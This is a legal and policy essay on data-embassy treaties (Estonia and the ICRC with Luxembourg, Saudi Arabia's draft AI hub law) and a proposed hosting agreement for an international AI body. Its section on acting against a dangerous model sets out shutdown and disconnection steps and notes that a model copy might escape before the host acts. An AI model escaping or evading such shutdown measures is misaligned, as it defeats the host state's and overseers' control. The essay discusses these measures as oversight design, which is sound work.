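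Luxembourg's law still fills any gaps in the agreement, which therefore gives Estonia less than its chief information officer, Siim Sikkut, claimed when he told Euronews (2019) that "it's our territory, our jurisdiction". Luxembourg's government told parliament that the centre is not an embassy in law and that the 1961 convention on diplomatic relations does not apply. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model*, 2026), the legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa describes a unique treaty regime that gives the data centre diplomatic status. On either view, the protection comes from a written agreement between two parties. This is encouraging for an organization that has no embassies, because it could seek a similar agreement.

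Either state can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg may then hand the data and equipment only to Estonia's authorized representative. If nobody can identify that person, Luxembourg must guard the data like its own archives until a legal representative appears. The clause would be useful if another country occupied Estonia and sent someone to collect the servers.

### The Red Cross agreement

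The ICRC began in 1863 as a private association under Swiss law and has no member states, but its agreement with Luxembourg gives it the status of an intergovernmental organization. That makes the agreement a more direct precedent for the AI body than Estonia's. The parties signed it on 1 June 2022, Parliament passed the bill approving it on 13 July 2023 (Chambre des Députés, *Projet de loi portant approbation de l’« Agreement on the status and privileges*, 2023), and the agreement entered into force on 5 September.

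Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation de l’Accord entre le Grand-Duché de Luxembourg* (2022) contains the full text of the agreement, which takes several definitions from the Estonian agreement but covers more.

| Point | Estonia (2017) | ICRC (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Protected data centres | Space that Luxembourg provides | Space that Luxembourg provides or that the ICRC rents from a local company |
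| Data stored elsewhere | Not covered | Covered as archives, wherever it is |
| Hacking by Luxembourg | Not mentioned | Banned |
| Duty to protect the data centre | Yes | Only if Luxembourg provides it |
| Immunity for people | None | For official acts of staff and of experts, who can include a provider's employees |
| Cyber threats | Not mentioned | Luxembourg must warn the ICRC |
| Deadline for appointing arbitrators | Two months | None |
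| Notice to end the agreement | 24 months | Six months |

The ban on hacking is the most important addition. Luxembourg must not interfere with the ICRC's premises, property or archives "by cyber means". Raab-Gray and Marelli read this as covering anything a state does remotely to the ICRC's data or systems, including surveillance. The agreement also bans interception of data in transit. If the AI body's agreement used the same wording, the body would not have to persuade a court that hacking a data hall is equivalent to entering it, or that tapping the cable outside is equivalent to opening a diplomatic bag.

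The agreement makes the ICRC's part of a rented data centre inviolable without settling whether it counts as "premises". Raab-Gray and Marelli think that dedicated servers in a clearly marked area arguably count as premises and that a shared cloud does not, but that the data would be protected as archives either way. Luxembourg's duty to protect the building does not extend to commercial data centres. They explain that the authorities may be unable to give these the same security as a government data centre.

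If Luxembourg negotiates a treaty on data requests, like those made under the American CLOUD Act, Article 10 requires it to make clear that the ICRC's data falls outside the treaty. Raab-Gray and Marelli argue that this closes a practical gap, because an official asking for the data may never have heard of the ICRC's immunity.

Luxembourg's Council of State, which reviews bills before parliament votes, had doubts about two articles (Conseil d'État, 2023). It noted that the EU's data protection regulation contains no express exception for international organizations, and questioned whether a member state could narrow an EU law through a bilateral treaty. It also feared that the promise about future treaties would complicate negotiations with other states and harm cooperation with the EU. Parliament approved the agreement seven weeks later.

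The AI body would face the same objections and receive less goodwill. Luxembourg's government described the ICRC as its leading humanitarian partner, and the ICRC's data includes details of people caught up in wars. A legislator who would gladly protect those records might hesitate to do the same for a commercial model that can find security flaws.

### Proposals for AI computing

Many governments now want data embassies because they lack the electricity, water or money to build AI data centres at home, and hope to use computers abroad without giving up control of their data. The World Economic Forum calls these arrangements "digital embassies" and announced a framework for them at its annual meeting in Davos in January 2026.

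Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, argued at the launch session that a country cannot import another country's rivers or power grid, so it should consider moving its data centre abroad. Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026) reports that he wanted rules that countries could adopt without long negotiations, but worried that people would confuse the new "embassies" with real ones. The Swiss state secretary, Alexandre Fasel, also found the name misleading, but compared the framework to a "Vienna Convention for digital embassies" that would save states from starting each agreement from scratch. Both countries hope to be hosts, and Fasel promoted Switzerland's neutrality, stability and access to a supercomputer in Lugano.

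The framework appeared in May in the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), written with the consultancy Bain & Company. Unlike a Vienna Convention, it binds nobody and is meant to support bilateral agreements, but its advice is useful. It recommends logging every request by the host or a third party for access to data, letting an independent body such as a joint commission review the logs, and allowing encryption for which no intermediary holds a key. It also suggests time-limited guarantees so that a surge in the host's own demand does not displace the guest.

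Saudi Arabia has gone furthest towards a law. Its draft Global AI Hub Law, published in April 2025, is meant to attract foreign investment by letting data stay under the law of its owner's home country, according to CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty*, a law firm's note. It would create three kinds of hub:

- A private hub is for a foreign government's own use, under that government's law.
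- An extended hub also lets a private data centre operator serve customers there, still under the foreign government's law.
- A virtual hub is a commercial service that applies the law of the state where the customer is based.

The private hub comes closest to a data embassy. Bird & Bird's *KSA* reports that its premises, data and personnel would have privileges that mirror diplomats'. But only a "guest country" could have one, which Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) explains is a foreign state with a bilateral agreement. As drafted, the law seems to leave out international organizations, so the AI body would need an amendment, its own treaty, or a member state willing to sign for it.

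The draft would also let the host intervene or end agreements. According to Pinsent Masons, the authorities could "take action" on virtual hubs if they reasonably consider that hosting or processing content could harm the Kingdom or any other state. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* reports that the Council of Ministers could end any agreement in order to protect safety, national security and sovereignty. Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia unveils draft AI law* reports that private and extended hubs would then keep their privileges for the period set in the bilateral agreement, while virtual hubs would get a transition period of, for example, 120 days.

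| Text | Status | Written with AI computing in mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia and Luxembourg, 2017 | In force | No |
| Monaco and Luxembourg, 2021 | Signed | No |
| ICRC and Luxembourg, 2022 | In force | No |
| Bahrain's data embassy law, 2018 | Enacted | No |
| Saudi Global AI Hub Law | Still a draft in August 2026 | Yes |
| World Economic Forum framework, 2026 | Guidance | Yes |

No treaty or enacted statute appears to extend this kind of protection to AI computing by name. India has explored a data embassy in the United Arab Emirates, and Singapore has explored one in India, but neither plan has produced a published agreement that could serve as a template.

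In March 2026 drones struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf region, disrupting airports and shutting a stock market. Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* (2026) describes the idea as a bet that "legal jurisdiction can substitute for physical control", and points out that even Estonia's project relied on companies such as Microsoft and Dell. The criticism is fair, since no promise by a host state would have stopped the drones, but it is a better argument for keeping backups in several countries than for going without the promise.

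### What an organization cannot borrow from a state

Governments want digital embassies mainly because their own law applies inside. This would help the AI body little, because it can make staff rules but has no criminal code, police or courts. If an engineer stole the weights from a hub where the host's law did not apply, there might be no authority able to prosecute them. The AI body needs State H's criminal law to cover the hall and State H's officials to stay outside it. Ordinary headquarters agreements already provide for both.

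If Luxembourg ended the agreement, Estonia could carry on with the servers on its own territory, in Tallinn. The AI body has no territory to fall back on, so the terms for leaving matter more to it than to a government storing a backup.

Sovereignty may also help a state protect its data embassy against third states. Rachovitsa examines what third states owe a data embassy under diplomatic law, the law of war and the principle of sovereignty. If State N attacked the databases Estonia needs to govern, Estonia could complain of interference with its own sovereignty. The AI body has no sovereignty and would have to rely on State H's.

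The more practical protections in the Red Cross agreement do carry over: an inviolable room, data defined as archives, immunity for equipment and free use of encryption. The clause forbidding Luxembourg to disclose the ICRC's documents or allow their use in court without consent is harder to copy, because it rests on a privilege of non-disclosure that no other organization has. The AI body could argue for the same treatment of its weights, but it would struggle to explain why a court should never see a user's log that H already holds lawfully.

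### A draft agreement with State H

The AI body should negotiate these terms before it chooses a site, while several governments are still competing to host it. The time periods in the draft below are suggestions.

| Clause | What it would provide | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Archives | Archives include weights, checkpoints, training data and logs, on disk or in memory, wherever they are | ICRC, for data and equipment; none names weights |
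| Sites | An annex maps each site and the areas where the AI body may expand | The weather centre's agreement for Bologna |
| Rented halls | The AI body's marked-off part of a company's data centre is inviolable | ICRC |
| Emergency entry | Firefighters may enter if they cannot reach the shift officer; they accept an escort when one arrives and copy nothing | Europol, for the call; none found for escorts or copying |
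| Dangerous models | H may order a model stopped and cut the hall's outside connections while experts investigate | None in force; the Saudi draft reserves a vaguer power |
| Production orders | H tells the AI body of any order for its files before a company complies | None found; the Forum recommends a log of requests |
| Power and network | H guarantees enough electricity for storage, cooling and security, and warns the AI body before cutting the rest | Estonia, for communications; Europol, for priority in supply; none found for a guaranteed amount |
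| Deletion | After a breach, H deletes every copy and a minister certifies it in writing | None found |
| Disputes | An arbitrator appointed in advance can freeze a seizure within 48 hours | None found; Estonia's text has deadlines, but in months |
| Termination | 24 months' notice, and handover only to an authorized representative | Estonia |

State H will probably object that the definition of archives puts both a dangerous tool and evidence of crimes out of its reach. The ICRC decides in its "sole opinion" whether to waive an immunity, and H has good reason to refuse a company-like developer that much discretion. The AI body could agree to answer requests for a particular user's log within a week and to let an arbitrator review any refusal. H's experts could test the model on the AI body's machines without taking the weights.

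The annex raises a constitutional problem. When Luxembourg's Council of State reviewed the Red Cross agreement, it insisted that any complementary agreement would need parliament's approval, and H's lawyers could argue that each new site needs the same approval. It would be simpler for parliament to approve the expansion areas with the original treaty, as Italy did for the weather centre. H may still want to limit their size, since each new hall needs grid capacity.

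In a rented hall, the AI body's racks could block police who are investigating another customer, and the provider's technicians could claim immunity when asked to testify. The AI body can meet this concern by limiting the technicians' immunity to the contents of its files, so that they could still tell a court who entered the building and when. In exchange, H should accept some duty to protect commercial halls, which the Red Cross agreement leaves out. H could at least promise to respond to alarms and pass on warnings about hackers.

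A fire chief will not accept a rule that makes a crew wait at the gate for an escort. Under the draft, the crew can go in at once if nobody answers the phone, and the escort joins them later. The ban on copying should not slow anyone down. If H's firefighters wear helmet cameras, H could give the recordings to the AI body or let it check them before anyone else sees them.

### Acting against a dangerous model

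State H's most serious objection is that it must be able to act against a system that is causing harm. Its own hospitals and power stations may be the first affected, and no sensible government would agree to wait for a committee of foreign experts to meet before acting.

H might propose the Saudi wording, which would let it "take action" whenever it reasonably considered that the model could harm someone. The AI body should refuse, because a suspicion would be enough and the action might include copying the weights. A better clause would set out steps in a fixed order:

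1. H orders the AI body to stop a particular model, and the AI body obeys at once even if it disagrees.
2. If harmful traffic continues, H disconnects the hall's network cables from outside and, as a last resort, its power.
3. Within 72 hours, experts from several member states, including H, examine the logs inside the hall and report on whether the model can safely restart.
4. The weights stay encrypted in the hall throughout, and nobody copies them.

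A false alarm would lose the AI body a few days' work, which is much less harmful than a raid. H could misuse the power to put pressure on the AI body, so the clause should require H to compensate it for any order that had no reasonable basis. A copy of the model might also have escaped before H acted, but searching the hall would not recover it.

The hardest case is when the experts approve a restart but H still refuses. H will want the final decision, and it would be realistic to let it decide what runs on its territory. The AI body could then move the encrypted weights to another member state. It should not let H veto the move as well, since H could then withhold the model to extract concessions.

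### Orders, shortages and the end of the agreement

Prosecutors will object that notice of a production order could warn a suspect, particularly one in the AI body's management. The notice could instead go to one legal officer outside the management, whom both sides have approved and who must keep it secret. That officer could plead immunity in a closed hearing. H should also exclude the AI body's data from future treaties on data requests. Luxembourg's Council of State understood that, if another state refused such an exclusion, Luxembourg would have to make a formal reservation to the treaty.

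In an electricity shortage, H will want to supply homes and hospitals before a data hall, and it would be right to. The guarantee should therefore cover only the power the hall needs to keep its files, cooling and alarms working. Training can stop, provided the AI body has enough warning to save a checkpoint. The Estonian clause would not be enough because it gives priority when communications fail and does not mention power. H may say that the AI body should buy its own generators, which seems reasonable for the guaranteed supply.

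The deletion clause is the easiest for H to sign and also the easiest to break. H's intelligence services will not want a minister to certify what they hold, and its prosecutors may need some of the files for a trial, though the tribunal could keep that evidence under seal. Having a minister sign the certification at least gives one senior politician a reason to ask whether any copy survives.

A 48-hour freeze could conflict with the independence of H's courts, since a government cannot order a judge to obey an arbitrator. H's parliament would have to pass a statute giving the arbitrator's order legal force. H is more likely to agree if the arbitrator can do no more than seal the disks for a month while a full tribunal decides who is right. Under the Estonian agreement, a party can delay for three months before the other may ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint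 the missing arbitrators.

H may also want to be able to end the agreement in less than the 24 months that Estonia obtained. The ICRC accepted six months, but an AI developer could not build a new data hall in that time and would have to rent one. If H can already stop a dangerous model within minutes, it has less need to end the agreement quickly.

The rule on handover matters most if the AI body collapses and its members disagree about who represents it. Under the Estonian wording, State H would have to guard the weights until a legal representative appeared, perhaps for years, which H and its neighbours may not want. The agreement could instead require H to destroy the weights, with the other members watching, if nobody with a valid claim collects them within a year.
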